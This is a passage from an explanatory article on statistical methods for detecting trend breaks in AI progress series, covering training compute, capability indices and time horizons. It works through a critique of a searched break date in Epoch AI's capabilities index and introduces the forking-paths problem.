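# Testing for trend breaks in AI progress data, and the forking-paths problem

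## Growth trends, doubling times and the kinds of break

Researchers usually measure the pace of AI progress by plotting one number for each of many AI systems against the systems' release dates and fitting a line. The number may measure an input, such as the amount of computation used in training, or an output, such as the system's score across a large set of tests. The slope of the line is the rate of progress. A claim that progress has sped up or slowed down is then a claim that a single straight line fits the whole period badly and that separate lines before and after some date fit it better. Statisticians call such a change a structural break. Forecasts depend on whether there was a break, because anyone who extends a trend has to decide which part of the past to extend.

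### Logarithmic scales and the straight line

The longest of these data series is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model, usually counting only the final training run. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) gathers estimates for 123 systems from 1952 onward, spanning about twenty orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten). On a linear axis, the newest models would make the preceding seven decades look flat. On a logarithmic axis, each step up multiplies the quantity by ten, so constant percentage growth appears as a straight line and a change in the growth rate appears as a bend.

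A second reason to use the logarithm is that compute estimates tend to be wrong by a factor rather than a fixed amount. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of two is the same distance for a small model as for a large one. On a linear scale, the few largest models would determine the fit.

The standard model is

log10(C) = a + b·t

where C is training compute, t is the date in years, a is the level at t = 0, and b is the slope in OOMs per year. Moving one year forward adds b to the logarithm, which multiplies C by 10^b. For C to double, its logarithm has to rise by log10(2), about 0.301, and at b per year that takes log10(2)/b years. So:

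- growth factor per year = 10^b
- doubling time in months = 12·log10(2)/b, or about 3.61/b

Authors report growth in different units from among these, so it is hard to see whether their results agree. For example, three well-known figures for training compute are the 3.4-month doubling time in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 5.7-month doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues found for 2012 to 2022, and the 4.1-fold yearly growth from 2010 to May 2024 in Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*. Epoch AI is a research institute that keeps the main public database on AI models.

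| Published figure | Slope (OOMs/year) | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 1.06 | 11.5x | 3.4 months | about 1,500x |
| 5.7 months | 0.63 | 4.3x | 5.7 months | about 80x |
| 4.1x a year | 0.61 | 4.1x | 5.9 months | about 70x |

The last two rows express nearly the same finding in different ways. Three years contain 10.6 doublings at a doubling time of 3.4 months but only 6.3 at 5.7 months, so a difference of about ten weeks in doubling time puts the forecasts about twentyfold apart. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, which is 0.7 OOMs a year or a doubling every 5.2 months.

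### What one data point is

In the compute series, each point is one model, plotted by its publication date and the logarithm of its estimated FLOP. Few developers publish that figure, so analysts have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods. The first is to count operations from the model's design. For the transformer models behind today's chatbots, the rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of parameters, the number of training examples and the number of passes over the data. The second is to calculate from the hardware used and the training time. For example, OpenAI reported that training its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. A V100 can perform 125 trillion operations a second, but training runs reach perhaps 30% of that peak. At that rate, 2,500 days of 86,400 seconds each gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

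The choice of models also determines what a trend describes. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* covers more than 3,000 models. It flags some as notable (widely cited or widely used, for instance) and some as frontier, meaning they ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out.

The other two series measure ability. A single test is little use for this over many years, because, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, point out, weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%, and only the models in between are told apart. Their remedy was to stitch about 40 benchmarks together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the public version. Its formula, set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

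expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b·(C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The fitting procedure estimates every capability, difficulty and steepness together, and the estimate of C_m is the model's ECI. Each data point is therefore a statistical estimate with its own 90% interval. Each model has at least four benchmark scores in the informative middle range.

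ECI needs no logarithm, and it has no doubling time because its zero is arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but it could have chosen 30 and 50, which would change what a "doubling" means. Slopes are measured in points per year, and Epoch AI now puts the frontier's slope at 14. That number means little alone, but a slope twice as steep means progress twice as fast on this scale. Epoch AI refits all scores jointly as results come in, so an old model's score can shift slightly even when nobody has tested it again, which complicates trend testing.

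The third series is the time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave AI models 170 tasks and timed skilled people on most of them. The tasks take a person anywhere from seconds to many hours. In one of the easiest, which co-author David Rein described to Filan in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the model sees a few file names and has to pick the file likely to hold a password. Models succeed often on short tasks and seldom on long ones, so the researchers fit an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of human time for each model. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. This length is the time a person needs for the task, not the time the model spends on it. It was two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025).

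Time horizons, like compute, are plotted on a logarithmic axis. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or about 6.8 months. But METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, which matters for any claim about the newest models.

### Least squares, the bootstrap and the p-value

No line passes through every point, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing one. Ordinary least squares is the usual rule: measure the vertical distance from each point to the line, square the distances, add them up, and take the a and b that make the total smallest. Writing y for log10(C), and using bars for averages, the slope comes out as

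b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

The factor (t − t̄) gives the points at either end of the period the most influence on the slope, while a point in the middle has almost none. Squaring also gives outliers extra influence. The formula shows why slopes estimated over short windows are unreliable. Halving the period, with models arriving at the same rate, increases the uncertainty of the slope by a factor of about 2.8 (the square root of eight), because there are half as many points and they span half as much time.

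The bootstrap estimates how uncertain a slope is by refitting the line to many random resamples of the data. From a list of 91 models, for example, a computer draws 91 at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. It fits the line, records the slope, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the slopes is a 95% bootstrap interval. Sevilla and colleagues used 1,000 resamples, and each time they also multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 to allow for errors in the estimates.

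A bootstrap interval reflects only the random variation that the analyst resamples. Kwa and colleagues got the 95% interval of 166 to 240 days for their 207-day doubling time by resampling families of tasks, then tasks, then individual attempts. The interval covers the chance that another batch of tasks would have given another slope, but not the chance that companies might have released other models, which they examined separately. A batch of unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon at once. Because the models share this error, Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than the horizon of any one model. Confidence levels also differ between sources. Sevilla and colleagues report 95% intervals, while Epoch AI mostly reports 90% intervals, which are narrower for the same data.

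A p-value is the probability, assuming a null hypothesis such as "the old trend continues", of a result at least as far from the hypothesis's prediction as the one observed. Kwa and colleagues report that o3 lies above the long-run trend with p = 0.006. If o3 belonged to the old trend, a gap at least that large would occur about six times in a thousand. Many fields treat p-values below 0.05 as significant by convention.

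The p-value of 0.006 is not the probability that the trend stayed the same, and it doesn't make an acceleration 99.4% likely. Calculating that probability would require knowing how plausible an acceleration was beforehand. The p-value also assumes a model of how far points normally scatter, and that nobody picked the test after seeing which result looked striking. Even a very improbable high point cannot show whether the trend became faster or one AI model did unusually well by chance. The authors write only that the trend "may" have become faster.

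### Why intervals become lopsided

A symmetric interval for the slope becomes asymmetric when converted into a doubling time, because the conversion divides by the slope. This stretches the slow-growth end of the interval and compresses the fast-growth end. For example, Epoch AI's published estimate for February 2022 to May 2024 is 4.4x a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5x to 11.8x. As a slope, this is 0.64 OOMs a year, with an interval from 0.18 to 1.07, which extends about as far below the estimate (0.47) as above it (0.43). As a doubling time, it is 5.6 months, with an interval from 3.4 to 20.5 months, which extends about two months below the estimate and nearly fifteen above it. The interval is so wide that two years of data could not distinguish OpenAI's old pace from one six times slower.

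Once the slope's interval reaches zero, the converted interval for the doubling time no longer makes sense. For 13 game-playing systems, Sevilla and colleagues found a slope of 0.8 OOMs a year, with a 95% interval from 0.0 (rounded) to 1.1. They give the corresponding doubling time as 4.5 months, with an interval from −4.1 to 35.5 months.

The minus sign comes from resamples in which the fitted line sloped downward, since dividing 3.61 by a negative slope gives a negative number of months, or a halving time. Sorting the results causes the bigger problem. A line that rises very slightly has a huge positive doubling time and one that falls very slightly has a huge negative one, so two almost identical lines land at opposite ends of the list, and trimming the ends discards both. The resulting interval includes a doubling time of zero, which would mean infinitely fast growth, but excludes zero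 growth, which the data could not rule out. The slope's interval would be better translated as "any doubling time longer than about 3.3 months, up to and including never". The authors reasonably concluded that they could not find a consistent trend in games. It is safest to test and compare slopes, and to convert them into months only at the end.

### Slope breaks and level breaks

A trend can change in two ways. In a slope break the growth rate changes and the line bends without a jump. In a level break the line jumps or drops once, and may or may not carry on at its old slope. A single equation holds both:

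log10(C) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ) + d·[t ≥ τ]

The break date is τ, the change in slope is c, and the size of the jump is d. The square bracket equals 1 from the break date onward and 0 before it. If c and d are both zero, the equation is a straight line again.

Suppose compute starts at 10^20 FLOP in year 0 and grows by 0.5 OOMs a year, reaching 10^22 in year 4. In one scenario, the slope then rises to 0.8 OOMs a year. In another, compute jumps fourfold (0.6 OOMs) once, perhaps because a company opens a much larger data centre, and then continues to grow by 0.5 OOMs a year. The table gives log10(C).

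| Year | No break | Slope break (0.5 to 0.8) | Level break (+0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 22.6 |
| 5 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 23.1 |
| 6 | 23.0 | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| 7 | 23.5 | 24.4 | 24.1 |
| 8 | 24.0 | 25.2 | 24.6 |

The two broken series are equal in year 6, but two years later they differ by a factor of four, and the gap keeps widening. An analyst with noisy data up to year 6 would struggle to tell which series they had, even though the two lead to very different forecasts. An analyst who allows only for a bend will fit a bend to a jump, and will report a continuing acceleration when it has already ended.

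The choice also affects results on real data. Epoch AI fitted both forms to the same frontier models from 2010 to May 2024. Allowing only a bend, the best fit put the change in January 2018, with later growth of 3.33x a year, a doubling time of 6.9 months. Allowing a jump as well moved the change to June 2018 and raised the later growth to 4.35x a year, a doubling time of 5.7 months.

### Record series, release dates and errors in the data

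The textbook forms of least squares, bootstrap intervals and p-values assume that each point's distance from the line is an independent random error. A record series violates that assumption because it includes only models that beat every earlier model, so each point must lie above the last, and whether a model is included depends on the results before it. A record series would rise even if models weren't improving. Among 100 models drawn at random from one unchanging distribution, an average of about five would set a record, and a line through those records would slope upward.

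One extreme model can also keep later models from counting as records. Sevilla and colleagues looked at compute records from 2016 to 2022 with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems with exceptional compute budgets. Excluding them raised the number of records from seven to nine, because models they had surpassed now counted, and it also made the fitted trend faster. They caution against fitting trends to record-setting compute because outliers are likely to dominate. Another problem is that a long period without a record is evidence of a slowdown but adds no point to the series. Using the top ten models at each date reduces these problems but does not remove them, because whether a model makes the top ten still depends on earlier models.

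Release dates are also irregular. Least squares doesn't require even spacing, but months with many releases influence the fit more than months with few, and nobody can date a break more precisely than the gap between the models on either side of it. METR has limited capacity and skips some releases, so a gap in its series may only reflect which models it tested. Where only the year of publication is known, Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* prescribes 1 July, which may be off by six months. At 0.6 OOMs a year, a six-month date error is equivalent to a 0.3 OOM error in compute, or about a factor of two.

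If five models released a year apart lie exactly on a slope of 0.6 OOMs a year (a doubling time of 6.0 months), overstating the compute of the last one by a factor of two raises the slope to 0.66 (5.5 months). The same error in the middle model doesn't change the slope. With only three models, spread evenly over a single year, the same error in the last one raises the slope from 0.6 to 0.9 and shortens the doubling time from 6.0 months to 4.0. In a large sample, such errors mostly cancel if they are independent. A constant error shared by all the models doesn't affect the slope, because it shifts the whole line up or down. A shared error that drifts over time does bias the slope, and bootstrapping over models won't reveal it. If estimates are right at the start of a three-year window but have gradually risen to double the true values by the end, the slope gains 0.1 OOMs a year, and a true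 doubling time of 5.7 months comes out as 4.9.

A factor of two is also somewhat optimistic for recent models. Epoch AI now grades its estimates by 90% ranges: within a factor of 3 for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". GPT-4 is rated "Speculative" because its estimate rests on second-hand reports about the training run. A factor of 31 is 1.5 OOMs, or two and a half years of growth at 0.6 OOMs a year. When such a model is among the last few points of a series, it has the most influence on the slope in the period where people are looking for a break.

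## Testing for a break at a known date and at a date found in the data

A trend line that is allowed to bend always fits a series at least as well as a straight line, because the fitted bend can be zero. A better fit is therefore evidence of a break only if the improvement is larger than random scatter around an unchanged trend would produce. How much improvement scatter would produce depends heavily on how the analyst picked the break date. An improvement that would be convincing at a date chosen in advance can be unremarkable when it is the largest found across several thousand dates.

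### Segmented regression

Segmented regression fits separate lines to successive stretches of a series, using the equation for slope and level breaks:

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ) + d·[t ≥ τ]

Here y can be any measured quantity, such as the logarithm of training compute or an ECI score. The term with the slope change c is called the hinge. The two lines have to meet at τ unless the model also includes the jump term d. Including both terms gives the same lines as fitting the data before and after τ separately.

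If the analyst already has a date for τ, either version is ordinary least squares with an extra column or two. In the hinge column, a model released six months after τ has the value 0.5, and every model released before τ has a zero. If the date is unknown, the usual method is to fit the regression at many candidate dates and choose the one with the lowest residual sum of squares (RSS). In *Structural Breaks* (2012), the econometrician Bruce Hansen recommends plotting the RSS against the candidate dates. A sharp V means that the break date is estimated precisely, while a weak break, or no break, would produce a poorly defined minimum.

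### The Chow test for a date fixed in advance

The standard test for a break at a known date goes back to the economist Gregory Chow. The analyst fits a straight line to the whole series, which leaves a residual sum of squares RSS₀, then fits the broken line, which leaves a smaller one, RSS₁, and calculates

F = ((RSS₀ − RSS₁) / q) / (RSS₁ / (n − m))

Here n is the number of points, m is the number of coefficients in the broken line, and q is the number of those coefficients that the straight line lacks. A hinge has q = 1 and m = 3, and a hinge with a jump has q = 2 and m = 4. The top of the fraction is the improvement in fit per extra coefficient, and the bottom is an estimate of the noise.

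If the trend never changed, and the errors are independent, normally distributed and have the same variance throughout, F should be around 1. With 17 points and a hinge, it exceeds 4.6 in 5% of such series and 8.9 in 1%. In this case, F has q = 1 and n − m = 14 degrees of freedom.

These percentages hold only if the analyst chose τ independently of the data. It could be the date a law took effect or a date named in a forecast, but not a date the analyst noticed on the graph.

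### Why a searched date needs a different table

Suppose again that the trend never changed. At any single date, F has a 5% chance of exceeding its 5% critical value. If an analyst calculates F at hundreds of dates and reports the largest, the chance of exceeding that value is higher. But these are not hundreds of independent tests, because moving τ by a week hardly changes the fitted line or F. The critical value for the largest F should therefore be higher than for one test, but lower than for hundreds of independent tests.

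The statistician Robert Davies studied a deeper problem in 1977 and 1987. If there is no break, c = 0 and τ drops out of the equation, because a bend of size zero leaves the line straight wherever it is placed. The theory behind the ordinary F table assumes that each parameter has a true value and that the estimates settle near it as data accumulate. Without a break, τ has no true value, and the estimated date falls where the noise looks most like a bend. *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative* (Davies, 2002) extends his results to ordinary regressions in which the analyst must also estimate the amount of noise.

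In 1960, Richard Quandt proposed using the largest statistic over all candidate dates, according to the review *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018). In 1993, Donald Andrews provided the general theory of how large that maximum gets by chance. Econometricians now call the procedure the Quandt–Andrews test or the sup-F test, with "sup" short for supremum, the highest value. Its critical values depend on how many coefficients may change and how much of the series the analyst searches. The values below are for one coefficient and come from *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003), which corrects the original table using 100,000 simulations. The column for a fixed date gives the ordinary large-sample value.

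| Chance of exceeding it without a break | Date fixed in advance | Best date in the middle 70% | Best date in the middle 80% | Best date in the middle 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.71 | 7.12 | 7.58 | 8.13 |
| 5% | 3.84 | 8.68 | 9.11 | 9.71 |
| 1% | 6.63 | 12.16 | 12.59 | 13.17 |

Searching the middle 80% of a series for a break date more than doubles the 5% threshold for the F statistic, to 9.11. In a large sample, an F of 9.11 at a fixed date would have a p-value of 0.0025, so a break found by searching must reach that level to be significant at 0.05. This is about the correction an analyst would make for trying 20 unrelated dates. Widening the search raises the threshold only slowly, because most of the added dates are close to dates already searched.

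The search skips possible break dates near both ends of the series because a line fitted to two or three points can have almost any slope. Hansen recommends excluding 15% at each end. The test therefore has little power to detect a change in the latest few points, which requires separate tests.

Andrews's theory assumes a large sample and explanatory variables whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time, and both assumptions can greatly affect the result. In Hansen's example, a model of US gross domestic product with quarterly data from 1960 to 2011, the search gave a test statistic of 27 for seven coefficients, above the 1% critical value of 26.72, with a p-value of 0.008. When Hansen simulated the test on artificial data without a break, keeping the actual explanatory variables, the p-value rose to 0.106, which is not significant even at 10%. This series had about 200 observations,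 many more than most series of record-setting AI models.

### Christiano and the break in US GNP

An analyst who picks a break date after looking at the data has searched for it, even without running a search program. Around 1990, economists were debating how much of an unexpected rise in national income lasts. Some suggested that existing estimates were too high because they ignored a break in the trend of postwar US gross national product (GNP). Christiano (1992), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, replied that the evidence did not justify rejecting an unbroken trend. The conventional p-values overstated the case for a break because they treated the date as given, when researchers had chosen it after examining the data.

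An analyst who looks at a graph, notices a bend and runs one Chow test there is doing a search of this kind. The analyst computes only one F statistic, but has already ruled out by eye the dates where nothing seemed to happen. The appropriate critical value is therefore much closer to 9 than to 4, even if the published analysis mentions only one date.

### Several breaks

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method in 1998 to series with more than one break. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) describes their three kinds of test: no breaks against a stated number, no breaks against an unknown number up to some limit, and a given number of breaks against one more. The paper introducing the software package *sysbreak* (2026) recommends starting with a test of no breaks against any number up to, say, three. If that test rejects the unbroken line, the analyst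 tests one break against two, then two against three, and stops when an added break does not significantly improve the fit.

Trying every combination of dates soon becomes impractical, but a series of n points contains at most n(n + 1)/2 stretches, or 153 for 17 points. The computer can fit each stretch once and then find the combination that covers the whole series with the lowest total RSS.

When an AI progress series may have several breaks, their dates should be estimated together. A simpler method is to find the best single break, split the series there, and look for further breaks in each part. This works when the breaks are changes in the average level of a series. But Casini and Perron cite a 2017 result that it can fail for breaks in a linear trend, because a model with one break may not locate any of the true dates, however much data there is. AI progress series are linear trends,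 so the simpler method is risky for them.

Short series also leave few data points for each estimated quantity. A model with two breaks and a jump at each has three separate lines, with six coefficients in total, plus two break dates. With 17 points, that is about two points per quantity.

### How serial correlation produces false breaks

So far we have assumed that the errors are independent, so knowing that one point is above the trend doesn't help predict the next error. Serial correlation means that neighbouring errors resemble each other. If one point is high, the next few tend to be high too, and the series drifts away from its trend and back again. A long enough drift looks like a change in the trend. *An MDL approach to the climate segmentation problem* (2010), on climate records, warns that positive correlation is easily mistaken for shifts in the average. Simulations in *Generalised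 mixed effects models for changepoint analysis of biomedical time series data* (2024) show that correlation generally increases the number of false positives in methods not designed for it.

If half of each error carries over to the next point in a long, evenly spaced series, the true variance of a fitted slope is about three times what the ordinary formula gives, because (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 3. F is then about three times too high on average, so an apparent F of 10 corresponds to about 3.3 after correction.

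The scores of AI models released close together are likely to be correlated. A developer often releases several models built on the same base within a few months, and a training method that puts one model above the trend tends to put its successors there as well. In an index like ECI, models from the same period are also scored on many of the same benchmarks, so quirks in those benchmarks affect their scores together.

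Robust versions of the sup-F test replace the ordinary noise estimate with one that allows for correlation between errors. But a break that the analyst has not modelled also makes neighbouring errors look correlated, so the correction can keep the test from detecting it. Casini and Perron describe simulations in which the power of one common version fell towards zero as the true break grew. Another remedy is to simulate the critical values. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that Andrews's values perform poorly when the explanatory variables are highly persistent or the size of the errors varies. They instead used a wild bootstrap, which builds artificial series without a break by randomly rescaling each point's error, so that noisy stretches stay noisy.

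### Information criteria

Many analysts skip the F test and compare the two models with an information criterion, a score that adds a penalty for each parameter to a measure of misfit. Lower is better. For least squares, apart from a constant, the two common ones are

AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n)

where k is the number of parameters. AIC, the Akaike information criterion, charges 2 for each parameter. BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, charges ln(n), which is 2.8 for 17 points.

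The standard derivations of the penalty for an extra parameter assume, as the F table does, that the parameter is well behaved. A break date found by searching the data is not, and it can improve the fit by much more than an ordinary coefficient. Nakajima and Ninomiya (2025), in *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models*, derived the correct AIC penalty for the date. It is 6 instead of the usual 2 if the line jumps at the break, but still 2 if the line only bends. Their proof for the second case assumes that the bend is real, so 2 may still be too small for testing whether there is a bend at all.

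BIC has a similar gap. *GRACE* (2026), a paper on methods for finding change points, adds two units of penalty for each bend, one for the new slope and one for the date, and notes that the penalty for the date is an extension of the original criterion. AIC is more permissive than BIC. When used to count changes in the average level of a series, it often finds far too many, according to the review *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024).

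In a series of 17 points, counting one parameter for the slope change and one for the date, the bent line has a lower AIC than the straight line when F exceeds 3.7, and a lower BIC when F exceeds 5.5. Both thresholds are well below 7.58, the 10% critical value for the largest F among dates in the middle 80% of a large sample with no break. A lower AIC or BIC is therefore weaker evidence for a break found by searching than a sup-F test that is significant at the 10% level.

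### Epoch AI's 2024 break in the capabilities index

In December 2025 Epoch AI applied this method to its capabilities index and found that the pace of frontier progress had nearly doubled around April 2024. Epoch published the scores, so readers can retrace the whole calculation.

The data covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The public index normally leaves out models from before 2023, which have few benchmark scores, but the analysts relaxed this rule to get a longer series. They then kept only the 17 models that beat every earlier score, from DeepMind's Gopher at 104.0 to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0.

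The analysts fitted a hinge without a jump at each of 5,000 candidate dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates. The lowest RSS was at 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, an increase of 85%. The broken line accounted for 96.5% of the variation in the record scores (R² = 0.965), but a straight line accounted for about 94%, as it would for almost any steadily rising series.

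Epoch AI later corrected its fitting method. Its analysts had moved the second line up or down to meet the first, which made the second line fit worse than necessary. At a reader's suggestion, they instead fit both lines together, with a hinge where they meet. The slopes changed by about 0.1 points a year and the break moved by one day, from 9 April to 8 April, so the result did not depend on the error.

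The comparison with a straight line came out as follows.

| | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two segments, searched date | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

Epoch AI converted these differences into an evidence ratio of 13.5 (from AIC) and a Bayes factor of 5.7 (from BIC) in favour of the break. Both numbers depend on the penalty for the break date. If the AIC penalty were 6, as it is for a jump, instead of 2, the two-segment model's AIC would be 47.6 and the evidence ratio would fall to about 1.8. Doubling the BIC penalty for the date would leave the two-segment model ahead by less than one point, 49.8 against 50.4.

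#### From AIC to F

We can also calculate the F statistic from the AIC figures. Subtracting their penalties of 4 and 8 leaves 44.8 and 35.6. The difference, 9.2, equals 17·ln(RSS₀/RSS₁), where RSS₀ and RSS₁ are the residual sums of squares without and with the bend. The ratio RSS₀/RSS₁ is therefore e^(9.2/17), or about 1.72. With one extra coefficient and 14 degrees of freedom left, F = 14 × (1.72 − 1), which is about 10.

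If somebody had fixed 8 April 2024 beforehand, this F would have a p-value of about 0.007, which is strong evidence. But the date came from a search of the data. The closest row in Andrews's table, for a search over the middle 80% of the sample, gives critical values of 9.11 at the 5% level and 12.59 at the 1% level. An F of 10 is therefore significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

Even this comparison is rough, because the table is for large samples. The three standard tests, Wald, likelihood-ratio and Lagrange-multiplier, turn the same drop in RSS into statistics that agree in a large sample. Here they give 12.1, 9.2 and 7.1. The highest almost reaches the 1% value, the middle one barely passes the 5% value, and the lowest does not reach the 10% value of 7.58. Seventeen points are too few for the table to give a clear answer. The table also assumes variables that do not trend,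 but calendar date rises steadily.

The remedy is to simulate critical values for this series. An analyst would keep the 17 release dates, generate scores from a straight line plus random noise, run the same search, record the largest F, and repeat this thousands of times. The p-value would be the share of runs in which the largest F reached 10. A more faithful version would simulate scores for all 149 models and pick out the records each time, because selecting the records is part of the method. Davies's approach is quicker and gives an upper bound on the p-value that depends on how much the fitted bend changes across the search range. For these 17 dates, searching raises the p-value from 0.007 to as much as about 0.04, even if the errors are independent, normal and have equal variance.

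#### What the 17 points look like

The errors do not look equally large. The first five records lie between 1 and 6.5 points from the broken line, and the later twelve lie at most about 2.5 points from it. The first five account for more than three quarters of the remaining RSS. When Epoch AI announced the result, it warned that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. Gopher's 90% interval runs from 82 to 110, while Gemini 3 Pro's runs from 152 to 158, yet least squares gives both scores the same weight.

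The early points also fit a steady rise of 8.3 points a year poorly. The record rose by 14.6 points in 14 weeks, from Gopher to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and then by only 8 points in almost two years, to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. The slower slope averages this fast rise and the much slower one that followed. Epoch AI reports that leaving out the earlier data would not substantially change its conclusions. This is plausible, because it would remove most of the fast rise but keep the slow period.

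The residuals also show signs of serial correlation. Five consecutive records, from Claude 3 Opus to o1-mini, fall below a single straight line fitted to the data, and six of the next seven fall above it. A real acceleration would produce this pattern, but so would errors that persist from one model to the next, and 17 points are too few to distinguish the two explanations.

Moving the hinge to other dates shows how well the data locate the break.

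| Break date tried | Released that day | F |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 1.3 |
| 1 September 2023 | none of the records | 4.9 |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 9.5 |
| 8 April 2024 (best fit) | none of the records | 10.0 |
| 24 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.5 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview and o1-mini | 6.9 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 4.3 |

The F statistic barely changes between late February and late May 2024, so the exact day chosen is not meaningful. Testing about four candidate dates per calendar day cannot make the estimate more precise than the releases allow.

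Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI released its first, o1-preview, on the September date. If someone had predicted in advance that the trend would bend that day, the test would have given an F of 6.9 and a p-value of about 0.02. Despite the lower F, that is stronger evidence than the search's p-value of 0.04, because a test at a predicted date needs no correction for searching. The p-value of 0.02 doesn't apply if we choose September now, with the scores already known. The hinge also forces the two lines to meet, so if the new models brought a sudden jump, the best-fitting bend could easily fall some months before it.

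A high F can also come from a gradual change, because a line with a bend fits a series that curves smoothly upward better than a straight line does. Epoch AI notes that it did not compare its model with smooth exponential growth. Its later report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), tried more curves and found an acceleration on three of four metrics.

#### The bootstrap intervals

To measure the uncertainty, Epoch AI resampled the whole dataset with replacement, picked out the records in each resample and fitted the two segments again. The 90% intervals were:

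| | Best fit | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85x | 1.3x to 3.1x |
| Break date | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The date is uncertain by 17 months, and the speed-up ranges from modest to a tripling. Intervals for break dates are often this wide, and they depend on the method. For the US GDP series, Hansen calculated one 90% interval from 1979 to 1982 and another, by a more cautious method, from 1981 to 2011, which excludes the best estimate of late 1980.

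In a separate exercise, Epoch AI resampled only the 17 record points, 2,000 times. The broken line had the lower AIC in 90% of these resamples and the lower BIC in about 80%, which the analysts took as a sign that the break is fairly robust. These percentages are not the probability that a break occurred. Each resample is drawn from data that already contain the apparent bend, so most resamples will contain it too, whether its cause was a real change or an unlucky run of errors. A test of the no-break hypothesis would have to resample from a series without a bend. Drawing 17 points with replacement also yields only about 11 different ones on average, but AIC and BIC are calculated as if the duplicates were new evidence, which makes it easier for the more complicated model to win.

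Resampling a record series can also lower the frontier but never raise it, because no resample can contain a model better than the actual record-holder. Each model is missing from about 37% of the resamples of the full dataset, and when a record-holder is missing, a weaker model takes its place. Without the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 125.8, the highest dated score left in that year is 121.9. The spread of the results therefore partly reflects how far the runner-up happened to be behind at each date, which has little to do with how the trend might otherwise have gone.

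The break date is hard to bootstrap. Seijo and Sen's *Change-point in stochastic design regression and the bootstrap* (2011) shows that the standard bootstraps fail for the date of a jump, and that collecting more data does not fix them. The bootstrap works better for the date of a bend, provided that the bend is real. But the procedure fits one bend to each resample, at whichever date fits best, so it would return a break date and a speed-up even for a series that had followed one straight line throughout.

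## The forking-paths problem

The sup-F test can correct for the choice of a break date because the alternatives, the other dates in the search range, are known. But an analyst also chooses which models to include, how to measure them and where the series begins, and no table gives critical values for those choices. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain why such choices distort a p-value even when a researcher makes each of them only once and in good faith. Their examples come from psychology, but the argument applies to any p-value.

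### Gelman and Loken's argument

A p-value measures how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Calculating it therefore requires knowing what the researcher would have done with other data sets that the study could have produced but didn't. The usual formula is correct only if the researcher would have run the same test on all of them, with the same variables and exclusions.

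Gelman and Loken write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the choices that go into the analysis. They distinguish four procedures.

| Procedure | Notation | Tests run | Does the stated error rate hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one possible test | T(y) | 1 | Yes |
| Choices fixed in advance | T(y; φ) | 1 | Yes |
| Choices that depend on the data | T(y; φ(y)) | 1 | No |
| Fishing: run many tests, report the best | T(y; φ_best(y)) | Many | No |

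They think researchers mostly run a single test, but make choices about it that depend on the data. When critics point this out, researchers take it as an accusation of fishing and answer that they ran only one test. This is usually true, but it doesn't show that they would have run the same test on different data.

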